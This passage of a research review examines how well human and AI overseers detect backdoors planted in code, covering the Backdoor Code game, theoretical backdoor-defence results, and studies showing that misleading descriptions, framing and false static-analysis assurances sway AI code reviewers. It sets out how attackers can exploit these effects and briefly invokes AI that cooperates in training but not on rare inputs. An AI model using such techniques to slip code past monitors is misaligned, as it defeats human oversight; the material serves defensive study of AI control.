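Counting the failures as wins for the overseer makes some sense, because a real project would reject code that fails its tests, so the tests are part of the oversight. But these wins don't show whether the overseer can recognise a backdoor. The rules also helped the author, since it could fail up to four times without anyone noticing, whereas a real project might well become suspicious of a contributor whose changes kept failing.

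Engels and colleagues examined separately how often authors produced working backdoors and how often those backdoors got past the overseer. Within the tested range, more capable authors won more games because they produced working backdoors more often, but their working backdoors were no more likely to get past a given overseer.

This could look like a decline in oversight. Suppose, for example, that the overseer detects half of all working backdoors, whoever wrote them. A weak author produces a working backdoor for 30% of the programs, so the overseer wins 85% of the games. A stronger author produces one for 80%, and the overseer's win rate falls to 60%. The stronger author is about 230 Elo points better, although the overseer still detects the same share of working backdoors.

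In this example the win rate can't fall below 50%, since an author can't produce working backdoors for more than 100% of the programs. A straight line in Elo ratings has no such floor. If the 10.0% comes from a single step of oversight, as the nearly flat line for overseers suggests, the overseer would have to miss at least 90% of the working backdoors. According to the summary, success in these games also falls towards zero beyond a capability gap of about 1,000, where overseers would have to miss nearly all working backdoors. Producing working backdoors more often can't explain this by itself. At some point better authors would also have to get better at avoiding detection, and the experiment showed no sign of that.

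That finding also has limits. Weak authors probably succeeded mainly on the easier programs, while strong authors also managed the harder ones, so the two groups of working backdoors may not be comparable. If hard programs leave less room for a subtle change, the comparison could hide a real improvement in the stronger authors' backdoors. In addition, none of the 14 models was especially capable by later standards, and a much better model might plan around its overseer in ways that these could not. The straight line may therefore still be right, but the experiment gives a reason to doubt it.

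### No clean programs

Engels and colleagues gave the overseer in Backdoor Code only programs with working backdoors, so they could not measure its false-alarm rate. An overseer that flagged everything without reading it would have won every game and earned the highest rating.

Without clean programs, the ratings can't separate an overseer's ability to recognise backdoors from its willingness to flag code. This makes it hard to interpret the most troubling result, that overseers' ratings barely changed with model capability. More capable models may really have been no better at recognising backdoors. Alternatively, weaker models may have flagged more code of every kind, while stronger ones were better at telling backdoored programs from clean ones but more reluctant to flag, and the two effects could have cancelled out in the win rate. Including clean programs would have settled the question,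 and APPS could have supplied them, since every game began with a clean APPS program.

For the same reason, a company can't use the 10.0% in the calculations it would need to make about its own reviewers. A 10% detection rate would be worthless if the false-alarm rate were also 10%, but with almost no false alarms it would still be of some use, particularly against an author who plants many backdoors. If the overseer had an independent 10% chance of catching each backdoor, it would have a 65% chance of catching at least one of ten, and catching one would be a reason to recheck everything else by the same author.

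### From puzzles to real software

The programs were also unlike most software that needs protecting. Most of the successful backdoors were simple conditions that responded to particular inputs, and Engels and colleagues describe them as typically obvious to human reviewers. They attribute this simplicity largely to the thorough tests in APPS, which left little room for anything more elaborate. Real projects often have less complete tests, and a backdoor may involve several files or outside components, so finding one is probably harder than in the game.

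On the other hand, real overseers have resources that the overseer in the game lacked. They can usually compare the new code with the old, run it, and ask its author to explain it. Several people and models may examine the same change. It is therefore hard to say whether the 10.0% figure is too high or too low for a real project, and I would not use it as a forecast.

The results are more dependable within the tested range, where writing a working backdoor was harder than catching one. Good tests seem to have been a large part of the reason. Engels and colleagues warn against being too reassured by this, because an error rate below 1% could still be disastrous in software that matters to national security. Their results also suggest that replacing an overseer with a generally more capable model may not be enough to improve detection, although the lack of clean programs makes this less certain.

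### Evidence since the study

Engels and colleagues ran most of their experiments between February and April 2025, on models that companies have since replaced. A brief search of the literature in October 2026 found no replication of the Backdoor Code game, with the same models or newer ones, and no critique devoted to it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites the study as an investigation of how oversight scales and proposes its own method for supervising AI agents while they work.

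The closest newer result covers only the overseer's side. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine language models as safety monitors on a task unrelated to code backdoors, in which the researchers could vary the strength of a telltale signal. At full strength, about 20 lines of ordinary code could detect the signal perfectly, but the models averaged 60.9% and the best reached 70%. More capable models did not have noticeably smaller shortfalls. The correlation between capability and shortfall was 0.15, which could easily have arisen by chance.

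With only nine models, the test could have detected only a strong relationship, so it doesn't show that capability is irrelevant. It does fit the nearly flat line for overseers in Backdoor Code, and it suggests a possible explanation. The same models scored 99.7% and 100.0% once the researchers told them what to compare, so they could detect the difference but did not check for it unprompted. Telling an overseer exactly what to check may therefore help more than replacing it with a more capable model. Even so, 16.2 percentage points of the shortfall remained after the models received the procedure, and *The Oversight Gap* does not establish whether greater capability would remove the rest.

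Practical experience can't yet fill the gap either. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production, and no known research on how to extend human oversight to very large amounts of AI output, including code.

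## Why reading and testing code misses backdoors

Most projects already defend against backdoors with automated tests and a reviewer who reads the diff. Both will probably fail at times, for four reasons. Tests try only some of the possible inputs, and the trigger may not be among them. A planted flaw can look like an honest mistake. The facts that would expose it may lie in code the reviewer never opens. And no general procedure can work out what every program does. A careful reviewer may still find a backdoor despite these limits.

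### Rare triggers

Suppose a backdoor responds to exactly one value of a 32-bit number, which is a number stored in 32 binary digits. There are 2^32 such values, or about 4.29 billion. If each test picks a value at random, the chance that at least one of N tests hits the trigger is:

1 − (1 − 1/2^32)^N

For a million tests this comes to about 0.023%, or 1 in 4,300. An even chance would take about 3 billion tests.

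Testing can still find a backdoor triggered by a single 32-bit value, because a computer that runs a small function a million times a second can try every possible value in about 72 minutes. If the trigger is a 64-bit number, the same computer would need about 400,000 years of random testing for an even chance of finding it.

Programmers usually test code with typical values, empty ones, and the largest and smallest the program should accept. This works well against honest mistakes, which often occur at those limits, but the author of a backdoor can pick any trigger. In vsFTPd, the trigger was a smiley face in the username, which nobody testing the login would have had a reason to try. A test also needs an expected result, and nobody writes one for behaviour they don't know about.

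In a short, readable program, a reader usually doesn't have to guess a backdoor's trigger, because the program has to check for it somewhere, and reading the right line can reveal what a billion tests would miss. This applies to most of the backdoors in the study by Engels and colleagues. Reading helps less with large programs, which contain thousands of legitimate special cases, because the reader has to decide which special cases have no good reason to be there.

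### Flaws that look like mistakes

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) had programmers review a change that let users register for a web service. If the database returned an error, the new code wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. A careless programmer might do this to make errors easier to trace. Someone who could read the log and wanted the passwords might write the same lines. The researchers had inserted the flaw themselves, but a reviewer could not have learned that from the code.

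When the harm is plain from the code, the author's intent doesn't matter, because an exploitable hole should stay out of the program either way.

A reviewer still has to ask what the program is for. Code that lets one account skip the password check could be a backdoor, or the owners could have arranged it for a backup service. Which one it is depends on what the users and owners agreed to, which the code doesn't record. To deal with this, a team can require a stated purpose for every change and question any behaviour that goes beyond it. This will cause some false alarms, because programmers often tidy up unrelated code while making a change, but the programmer can usually explain those in a sentence.

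### Facts outside the change

If a new line passes a username to another function, the line's safety depends on what that function does with the name, and the function may be in a file that the diff doesn't include.

Reviewers often fill such gaps with favourable assumptions. The registration change also protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break. One participant who missed this flaw assumed that another part of the software could configure the method, and another assumed that there would be a separate security assessment. Braz and Bacchelli (2022), in *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, found that developers have trouble checking outside libraries and how parts of a program affect each other.

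The natural remedy is to let the overseer read the whole repository, which holds all of the project's code. *DREA* (2026) describes a system that does this with two AI models. A capable model hypothesizes a possible vulnerability and specifies what information is needed, and a cheaper model searches the repository for the relevant code. Most earlier systems judged single functions or added surrounding code according to fixed rules. The paper attributes most of its improvement in detection to the targeted search. Using the cheaper model for searching also keeps the cost down, because searching accounts for most of the text that the models process.

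*SecCodePRM* (2026) provides similar evidence. General-purpose models did poorly when they judged fragments of programs, and some missed a particularly large share of the vulnerable fragments. The paper takes this as a sign that the models need to see the rest of the program. That is plausible, but the result doesn't show how much the missing code would have helped.

Both papers study vulnerabilities in general rather than backdoors, so the size of the benefit for backdoors is unknown. An overseer with access to the repository may still lack relevant material, as the vsFTPd case showed. Extra material can also mislead an overseer, particularly if the code's author wrote it.

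### What Rice's theorem rules out

The fourth reason is Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. By this theorem, if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, such as opening a remote command line on some input, no procedure can examine every possible program and always determine correctly whether it has that property.

The proof relies on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually finish or run forever. If there were such a procedure, someone could write a program that used it to predict whether the program itself would finish, and then did the opposite. The procedure would therefore be wrong about that program.

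Suppose someone had a checker that could always determine whether a program opens a remote command line. For any program P, we could write a new program that first runs P in isolation, so that P cannot open one itself, and then opens a remote command line. The new program opens it only if P finishes, so we could use the checker to determine whether P finishes. Turing showed that no method can do this for every program, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

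Despite this result, a reviewer can sometimes be sure that a program has no backdoor. The theorem is about a single procedure that handles all programs, while a reviewer has one particular program to judge. For example, anyone can see that a function that only adds two numbers doesn't open a command line.

A procedure can also be reliable if it may answer "don't know". In many languages, the compiler, which translates source code into machine code, rejects any program that might mix up text and numbers, including some that never would when run. An overseer can likewise accept only code that it can show to be safe. This causes more false alarms, since the overseer also rejects safe code that it can't verify. It can reduce them by asking the author for a simpler version, because the author chose how to write the code and nobody is obliged to accept it.

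Rice's theorem also assumes that programs have no limit on their memory or running time. If a function takes one 32-bit number and always finishes, a computer can determine what it does by running it on every possible input. With larger inputs, this is still possible in principle but takes far too long, so in practice overseers are limited by time rather than by the theorem.

### A detection game with a random trigger

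*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) is a paper from the Alignment Research Center, an organisation that does theoretical research on AI safety. It defines a game between an attacker and a defender to study how much the defender can do in a reasonable time. The researchers had learned functions in mind, such as neural networks, rather than source code. They use a backdoor as an analogy for an AI model that cooperates in training but not on certain inputs that are rare in training.

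The game has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a clean function f, which answers 0 or 1 to every input, and a probability distribution D over the inputs.
2. A random draw from D determines the trigger.
3. The attacker, who now knows the trigger, chooses a backdoored function f\*. It must differ from f on the trigger, but the two may disagree on at most a share ε of the inputs drawn from D.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either f and a random input, or f\* and the trigger. The defender can study the complete description of the function and must accept or reject.

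The attacker knows the defender's method in advance. A class of functions is "ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ" if the defender has a method that wins with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the attacker does.

In the game, the defender receives a backdoored function half the time, so even high confidence doesn't guarantee good precision when triggers are rare.

Defence is possible because the trigger is random. If the attacker knew the trigger before choosing f, they could pick a function that already behaved oddly on the trigger and create f\* by removing that behaviour. Then f would look backdoored and f\* would look clean, so the defender could do no better than guess.

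Christiano and colleagues first consider a defender with unlimited computing time. They measure how flexible the class of functions is by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. The defender's lowest achievable chance of failure is roughly proportional to the VC dimension multiplied by ε, up to the 50% that guessing would give.

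To get this result, the defender runs the function on a random sample of inputs and learns a substitute from the outputs. Since the backdoor affects very few inputs, a small sample will probably miss it, so the substitute tends to give the same output as the clean function. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote of the substitutes' outputs on the suspicious input. If the vote disagrees with the original function's output, the defender rejects.

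For example, suppose ε is one in a million and the VC dimension is 10. The proof uses samples of about 200,000 inputs, and each sample has at most a 20% chance of including an input on which the two functions disagree. The bound on the defender's chance of failure is then 3 × 10 / 200,000, or 0.015%, plus a term that approaches zero as the number of votes grows. With a VC dimension of 100,000, the same bound exceeds 100%, so it provides no guarantee.

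A rarer trigger makes ordinary testing harder because the tester has to search for it. It makes the defender's job easier in this game, where the defender already has the suspicious input and only has to decide whether the function behaves strangely on it.

The learning method in the general proof is far too slow to be practical, so Christiano and colleagues also ask what a defender can do in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. They show that a defender can protect any class of functions that a computer can learn in polynomial time. Sometimes the defender can use an even faster method.

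Their example is a decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, with each answer leading to another question or a final result. If all inputs are equally likely, a result that comes after 20 questions applies to only about one input in a million. A backdoor that affects very few inputs therefore needs a long path of questions in either the clean tree or the backdoored one. The defender counts the questions asked about an input and rejects the input if there are too many. This rarely rejects a random input, because in a tree with 1,000 possible results, fewer than 0.1% of inputs reach one that takes 20 questions or more.

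Boolean circuits combine simple logical operations and can represent much more complicated functions. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can obfuscate a circuit, hiding how it works without changing what it does, so that no polynomial-time defender does noticeably better than guessing.

Of the paper's results, this negative one applies most directly to source code, because a program can do anything a circuit can. But it assumes that the defender has to judge whatever the attacker submits, whereas a software project can refuse code that nobody can read. Christiano and colleagues also point out that a defender with the secret key used to build their circuits could easily find the trigger, and they call for research on games in which the defender knows more about how the function was made. Code reviewers often have such knowledge, since they can look at the previous version,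 the project's history and the author's explanation.

The positive results are harder to apply to code review because whoever plants a backdoor in code chooses its trigger, which breaks the assumption that makes defence possible. A reviewer also has to judge a whole program before anyone has used it, without a suspicious input to examine. Christiano and colleagues avoided that version of the problem because earlier work had shown that it allows undetectable backdoors. Their game is closer to monitoring a program while it runs.

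Even so, code reviewers can borrow an idea from the defence of decision trees. The defence only checks whether an input took a path that hardly any input takes, without trying other inputs or guessing the attacker's purpose. A reviewer can look for such paths in a program and ask the author to justify any condition that almost no input would meet.

### How often people find the flaw

We can't predict from this theory how often a real reviewer succeeds. We need experiments to measure that, and most have tested whether people find ordinary vulnerabilities that the researchers already knew about.

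*Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*, a dissertation from the University of California, Berkeley, describes an early study in which researchers hired 30 people to review the security of a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. Nobody found all seven. Effectiveness was low and varied greatly among reviewers, and neither experience nor education predicted it.

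Reviewers who reported more of the real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. We would expect this if reviewers differed partly in how willing they were to flag code, not just in how well they recognised flaws. Hiring the reviewer who finds the most vulnerabilities could therefore just mean hiring the one who is most willing to flag code.

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, tested whether reviewers are more likely to notice a flaw that looks familiar. In an online experiment, 146 participants, most of them professional developers, reviewed a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' holidays. The researchers did not tell them the study was about security. They randomly assigned 80 participants a version that put user input directly into a database query, a standard textbook flaw known as SQL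 injection. The other 66 received a version that failed to check a quantity, so a user could gain by entering a negative number.

| | SQL injection | Unchecked quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 80 | 66 |
| Found it in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found it only after a warning | 13 | 7 |
| Never found it | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

Both flaws come from failing to check what the user enters, and the code change contained everything needed to spot them. Participants found the SQL injection, a textbook flaw, about three times as often as the unchecked quantity. The warning told those who had missed a flaw that the code contained a vulnerability, but not which kind. It helped nearly half of those who had missed the SQL injection, but only 13% of those who had missed the unchecked quantity.

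The second flaw is probably the better guide to backdoors, because an author doesn't have to use a pattern that reviewers know from textbooks. Some of the participants who missed this flaw had found something else. The researchers had also included an ordinary bug in the change, and eight participants mistook it for the vulnerability. Reviewers may think they are done once they have found one fault.

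The later experiment with the registration change tested the effect of instructions more directly. Its 150 participants reviewed 160 lines of code with two flaws, the password in the log file and the outdated MD5 method. One group received no special instructions, and another was told to look for security problems. Two more groups were told the same and also given a checklist. One group's checklist had 22 general items, and the other's had 7 items that all applied to the change.

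Of the 33 participants without special instructions, one (3%) found the flaw in the log and seven (21%) found the outdated method. Among the 117 who knew to look for security problems, about 46% found the flaw in the log and about 62% found the outdated method. The checklists made no significant difference, but each group had only about 40 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

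A single sentence of instruction therefore had a large effect, which fits what *The Oversight Gap* found for AI models that knew what to compare. Many participants who didn't get the instruction explained that they had concentrated on the code's structure and readability. But more than half of those who did look for security problems still missed the password in the log. Those who missed the outdated method mostly said they lacked the necessary knowledge, which an instruction can't supply.

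Both experiments used only vulnerable code, so they didn't measure how many false alarms the warning or the instruction would cause on clean code. A lower threshold for reporting flaws probably explains less of the improvement here than it would with yes-or-no verdicts, because participants had to point out the actual flaw. The setting was also artificial, since participants were volunteers who reviewed unfamiliar code for a five-dollar donation to charity and had no colleagues to ask.

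Participants with more years in the job did not clearly do better in either experiment, much as in the Berkeley study. In 2021, participants who reviewed code often did better, as did those who thought about vulnerabilities when writing their own. In 2022, people who spent longer on the review were more likely to find the password in the log. That is only a correlation, but it is a bad sign for companies where each reviewer has a growing number of changes to review.

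Records from real projects suggest that code reviewers usually pay little attention to security. Braz and colleagues cite a study of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, in which only about 1% of reviewers' comments addressed possible security flaws. Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), who studied the related Chromium OS, note that many open-source projects that require code review still find large numbers of vulnerabilities after release.

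People have tested reviewers much less often on deliberately hidden flaws. In a university exercise called Hack-a-Vote, groups of students spent two weeks adding malicious changes to a simple voting machine's software. Each group then had a week to inspect two machines that other groups had altered, without comparing them directly with the original code. Dan Wallach, who ran the exercise, said in *Hack-a-vote* (2008) that the students "will often, but not always, find the hacks".

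This is encouraging, since the students were up against people trying to fool them. But they knew that someone had tampered with the software, and they had a week to look for the tampering. The program was also small, and Wallach warned that the software in real voting machines is much larger and more complex. A reviewer with a queue of changes and no particular reason to be suspicious would surely do worse.

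### What AI models find by reading

AI models mostly did no better in 2024, even though they don't get tired of a long queue. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024) introduced PrimeVul, a collection of vulnerable and harmless functions, and used it to test seven code models. PrimeVul's labels are more reliable than those of earlier collections, and its mix of vulnerable and harmless functions is closer to that of real software.

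One of its measures is the share of vulnerable functions a model misses when the threshold is set to flag at most 0.5% of harmless functions. That limit is loose for a large company, as it would allow about 500 false alarms in the earlier example of 100,000 changes.

*Vulnerability Detection in Popular Programming Languages with Language Models* (2024) describes low F1 scores as the major issue with the results on PrimeVul and a similar collection, DiverseVul. The F1 score combines precision and the detection rate, and is low if either is low. Models also had trouble with projects outside their training data, a serious weakness in a reviewer of new code.

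PrimeVul also scores models on pairs of functions, and *DREA* introduces a newer Python test set of vulnerabilities paired with their fixes. Pairs are useful because the two versions are nearly the same. A model that flags everything will never classify both correctly, and one that guesses at random will do so for a quarter of the pairs. To do better, a model has to detect the few lines that differ.

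By early 2026, results for reading code without running it were still mixed. In *SecCodePRM*'s tests on program fragments, larger general-purpose models were more precise than smaller ones but still missed many flaws. GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had fairly high precision but only a moderate detection rate. The paper's own model, which is much smaller but was specially trained in code security, had the best overall result. As with the people in the experiments, security knowledge seems to have mattered more than general ability. However, these were not the most capable models of 2026, and the comparison comes from the winning model's developers.

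Newer benchmarks such as *VulnGym* (2026) and *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (2026) test AI agents on whole repositories instead of isolated functions. *DREA* also checks whether a model's explanation matches the documented cause of the vulnerability. A model that flags the right function for the wrong reason may lead a developer to fix something harmless and leave the real flaw in place. These tests are closer to a reviewer's work, but their scores reflect skill at searching as well as reading.

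A high score on known vulnerabilities would also be limited evidence that a model can find backdoors. Collections of known vulnerabilities, like lists of known backdoors, leave out whatever nobody has found yet. If a flaw and its fix have been public for years, a model may have seen both in training and remember the answer, which it could not do for a newly planted backdoor. The backdoor's author may also have deliberately made it look correct. Detection rates from these collections are therefore more likely to overstate than to understate how many backdoors a model would find by reading code.

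## How information around the code changes the verdict

In tests on known vulnerabilities, an AI model is usually given code and has to return a verdict. A deployed AI reviewer reads much more than the code. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, note that the review tool PR-Agent puts a change's title and description into the same request as the diff. Another tool, CodeRabbit, adds the author's notes on each step of the change and the verdicts of automated scanners. Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, describe autonomous reviewers that also search the project's files, its review history and the web.

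Some information around the code helps, since a reviewer needs to know what a change is for. But whether the code contains a vulnerability doesn't depend on who wrote it or how they describe it. The overseer often can't verify the description, and whoever planted a backdoor probably wrote the description too.

### Three effects on identical code

Shahriar and colleagues tested whether such context changes a model's verdict when the code stays the same. They used five open models and three commercial ones (GPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). The code included 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions from PrimeVul, each with its fixed version, along with 1,242 Java and 970 Python samples, all vulnerable. Each model judged the code after a neutral request, and again with reassuring and alarming versions of three kinds of context.

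The halo effect occurs when a good impression of one quality influences the judgement of an unrelated one. To test it, the researchers attributed the code to either a senior security engineer or a newly hired junior developer. In a second version, they attributed it to either a long-time or a first-time contributor. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) earlier described a similar "authority bias" in AI models that judge whether code is correct.

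The framing effect occurs when the way a question is presented changes the answer. One pair of requests stressed either the benefit of recognising safe code or the harm of missing vulnerable code. Another pair asked the model either to confirm that the code followed security guidelines or to find violations.

Anchoring means that the first piece of information someone receives pulls their later judgement towards it. In a classic experiment, people who saw the random number 65 estimated that African countries made up 45% of the United Nations, while those who saw 10 estimated 25%. In the code test, the models received a statement that an automated analysis had marked the code safe or vulnerable, or that the code had passed or failed earlier checks.

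The average effect was 33.2% for framing, 23.5% for anchoring and 18.4% for halo. These percentages come from the following formula, in which the difference always counts as positive:

relative gap = difference between the detection rates with alarming and reassuring context / detection rate with the neutral request

Shahriar and colleagues averaged the 33.2% figure over both wordings, all three languages and all eight models. It means that switching between the two framings changed the detection rate by about a third of its neutral value, not that a third of the verdicts changed or that detection fell by 33 percentage points.

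The same percentage-point change produces a larger relative gap when the neutral detection rate is lower. On the C and C++ code, an explicit earlier verdict changed the detection rates of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the open model Qwen3 Coder Next by about 28 percentage points each. The relative gap was 38% for Claude, whose neutral rate was 73%, and 70% for Qwen, whose neutral rate was 39%.

The averages also don't show the direction of the change. All eight models detected more vulnerabilities with the alarming framing. But GPT 5.2 detected fewer when told that an earlier analysis had marked the code as vulnerable, and the researchers could not explain why.

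Opposite changes in verdicts can also cancel out in the detection rate. When Claude was told who had written the C and C++ code, it flagged 12 vulnerable functions only if the author was the junior developer, and 15 others only if the author was the security engineer. Its detection rate was therefore almost the same for both authors, even though 27 verdicts differed.

### More flags without better judgement

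The PrimeVul functions also have fixed versions, which can be used to measure false alarms. Across all models and kinds of context, the false-alarm rate changed by about 0.99 percentage points for each point of change in the detection rate. Precision stayed between about 49% and 55% for halo and anchoring, and varied somewhat more for framing. In signal detection terms, context moved the models' threshold for flagging code but hardly affected their ability to recognise vulnerable code.

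Alexopoulos and colleagues found a more extreme case in an experiment with six models and 497 files. A strong statement that the code was free of a particular type of vulnerability reduced GPT-4o-mini's detection rate from 97% to 4%. Its false-alarm rate also fell, from 97% to 2%, so the model went from flagging nearly everything to almost nothing. Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model tested, changed much less. Its detection rate fell from 96% to 89% and its false-alarm rate from 88% to 71%.

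Another explanation for the flat precision is that most models could barely tell the vulnerable functions from the fixed ones, so context could not have reduced that ability much. Half of the PrimeVul functions were vulnerable, so a model that flagged at random would have a precision of 50%. Even with the neutral request, Llama 4 Maverick flagged 91% of the vulnerable functions and 91% of the fixed ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better, with 73% and 63%. Context did not make the models much better at the task, but the experiment can't show whether it would harm a reviewer that was good at it.

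Some of the context might also be real evidence, since a beginner's code may deserve a closer look. Shahriar and colleagues reply that a closer look at clean code would find nothing, so the false-alarm rate should not rise. This is only partly convincing, because a reviewer with good reason to expect more flaws should accept weaker evidence of them, which raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate.

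The models' explanations are better evidence that something went wrong. GPT 5.2 judged nine vulnerable functions safe until it was told that a security engineer had written them, and then flagged all nine. It identified the real flaw in only two and was partly right about two more. For the other five, it gave a plausible but wrong reason. In one of those five, malformed input could crash the program, but the model reported a memory problem that did not exist.

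Nine cases is a small sample, but models also often gave wrong reasons without any suggestive context. Alexopoulos and colleagues checked the explanations behind correct verdicts on vulnerable files and found that 46% to 71% of them, depending on the model, pointed to an unrelated issue. A detection rate based only on verdicts would include all of these as successes.

Framing matters to honest teams as well, because they write the reviewer's instructions. On the C and C++ code, stressing the benefit of recognising safe code lowered detection by an average of 25 percentage points compared with neutral framing. Stressing the cost of a missed vulnerability left detection almost unchanged. A company that tells its reviewer to avoid needless delays should therefore expect it to miss more vulnerabilities as well as raise fewer false alarms. Asking for violations of the guidelines raised detection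 by 16 points, but also increased false alarms.

### Flaws that require reasoning

Context most influenced verdicts on flaws that a model can find only by following what the program does. These include division by zero, input that fails an internal check and stops the program, and "use after free", in which a program keeps using memory it has released. Context had less effect on flaws with a recognisable pattern, such as releasing the same memory twice.

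The halo effect changed detection by an average of 17.0 percentage points for flaws that require reasoning and 8.6 points for flaws with a recognisable pattern. Anchoring changed it by 16.8 and 10.5 points, and asking for compliance or for violations changed it by 23.2 and 18.0 points. The statements about benefits and costs affected both groups almost equally.

Shahriar and colleagues suggest that a model's assessment of the harder flaws is closer to its threshold, so a small influence is enough to change the verdict. The flaws they studied were all ordinary vulnerabilities, but many backdoors probably resemble the harder group, so context may affect verdicts on backdoors more than the averages suggest.

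### Assurances from analysis tools

An earlier verdict of "safe" or "vulnerable" gives a model nothing specific to verify. A static-analysis tool, which examines code without running it, can raise an alarm that a particular operation lacks a check or give an assurance that the check is there. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, October 2026) tested whether AI models notice when such notes are wrong, using 916 pairs of vulnerable and fixed PrimeVul functions, 11 model configurations from four vendors and 16,572 audits.

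Liu and Gao built their own analyser so they would know which notes were true. In the main experiment, models judged functions without notes, with true notes or with false ones. The false notes were either false assurances that a missing check was present or false alarms that an existing check was missing. Reading the function was enough to refute either kind. The researchers compared each false note with true notes about the same operations, so the mere presence of a note could not explain the result.

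Showing all the true notes raised accuracy by only about 2 percentage points, a change that chance could explain. The effect of false notes depended on what they claimed. With false assurances, deepseek-chat recognised 64% of the vulnerable functions, down from 75% with true notes. With false alarms, it correctly accepted 79% of the fixed functions, up from 67%. The false alarms seem to have prompted it to look for a check in the code, and it usually found one.

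Liu and Gao then repeated the test on seven new models, after fixing the hypothesis and analysis in advance. False assurances moved verdicts towards "safe" by an average of 11 percentage points. False alarms moved them about 6 points away from "vulnerable", contrary to the notes. Four of the seven models detected significantly fewer vulnerabilities when given false assurances, with losses of 13 to 19 points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the 11 configurations.

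In Liu and Gao's tests, deepseek-chat could usually refute a false assurance but often did not check it. They asked the model to check each claim separately, to test whether false assurances are harder to refute than false alarms because the model has to establish that something is absent. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. In its ordinary audits, however, it had disputed at least one note in only 28% of the answers with false assurances, compared with 80% of those with false alarms.

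This deference varies a good deal. In a later test on 300 unseen pairs, deepseek-chat lost only 6 points to false assurances, which chance could explain. In the same test, qwen-plus lost 11 points, though it had seemed unaffected in the main experiment. The functions were short, the models saw them in isolation, and most models ran without extended reasoning. A reviewer that can search the repository might check more, or it might receive assurances that are harder to refute.

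The result suggests that a tool's assurances need more care than its alarms, because an assurance can end the overseer's search. An alarm will probably lead the overseer to look at the code in question, as the second model in Datadog's system does.

### Comments that made no difference

*LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) reports contrary evidence. Thornton wrote 100 short vulnerable programs and tested eight models on versions that differed only in their comments. Comments written to mislead the reviewer had no statistically significant effect on any model, and detection rates changed by at most 5 percentage points. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so two of Shahriar and colleagues' three commercial models were tested in both studies.

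The type of flaw probably explains part of the difference. Most of Thornton's programs were 15 to 60 lines long, and he had confirmed that ordinary static-analysis tools could find every flaw. Flaws with recognisable patterns were also the least affected by halo and anchoring. The commercial models found 89% to 96% of the flaws without comments, which left little uncertainty for a comment to affect. That can't be the whole explanation, because the three open models found only 53% to 72%, and comments didn't significantly change their detection rates either.

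The placement of the misleading text may also matter. Thornton put it in the code, while Shahriar and colleagues put most of theirs in the request, where a model has more reason to accept it. Thornton also counted a flaw as detected if the answer contained a relevant keyword, which is a looser standard than requiring a clear verdict that the code is vulnerable. He used no clean programs, so a change in how readily a model flags code could show up only in the number of missed flaws.

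Finally, individual verdicts can change even when the average barely does. With the misleading comments, Llama 3.3 70B missed 12 flaws that it had found without comments and found 11 that it had missed. Thornton ran each case only once, so these changes could be random. The comments could also have reassured the model in some cases and made it suspicious in others, as in Claude's halo results. His study is good evidence against a large average effect on simple flaws, but it could not reliably detect an effect of a few percentage points.

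### Controlling what the reviewer sees

An attacker who controls the text around a change can exploit these effects to get vulnerable code accepted. The easiest defence is to tell the model to ignore that text, but this is unreliable. Shahriar and colleagues told models to base their verdicts only on the code's logic. This helped GPT 5.2 and Gemini, but a large effect remained in all five open models, and Claude became more susceptible.

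An instruction may also appear to work by chance. Liu and Gao presented the analyser's assurances as claims to verify, which raised deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances from 64% to 82%. But they had chosen this wording because it performed best of four on those same functions. On new functions, detection rose only from 38% to 45%, which was not significant.

Withholding the text is more dependable. Alexopoulos and colleagues removed the descriptions from changes that two real review tools had wrongly accepted, and the tools then detected the vulnerability in every case. Liu and Gao also cite a study called *ALIBI*, which found that isolating code from comments the model could not verify worked better than telling the model to distrust those comments.

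Removing assurances and comments can also deprive the reviewer of useful information. When Liu and Gao removed all the analyser's assurances, detection with otherwise true notes fell by 10 percentage points. Thornton advises against removing comments because DeepSeek Chat's detection rate fell from 93% to 89% when he did so. This evidence is weak because 89% was also its rate on the original code without comments, and the rates of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 rose.

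Shahriar and colleagues propose, but have not tested, a compromise. The reviewer would judge the code's security without the description, and use the description only to check whether the code does what its author says. This would prevent a reassuring description from influencing the security verdict. The author's name can probably be left out altogether, since it is little evidence of what the code does.

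A team can also have the model judge the code before it sees any outside information. Liu and Gao had deepseek-chat judge the code alone and then reconsider with the notes. This made true notes more useful, raising accuracy by 5 percentage points, but did little to protect against false assurances. An early verdict doesn't help if the model later accepts a false claim without checking it.

Checking the claims separately worked better. One request has a model compare each note with the code, and a second request, for the verdict, lists the claims that the code contradicts. On the 300 unseen pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances from 54% to 66%, with no loss of accuracy when the notes were true. Telling the model which claims were false seems to matter, because leaving out the false claims had helped only half as much in an earlier test.

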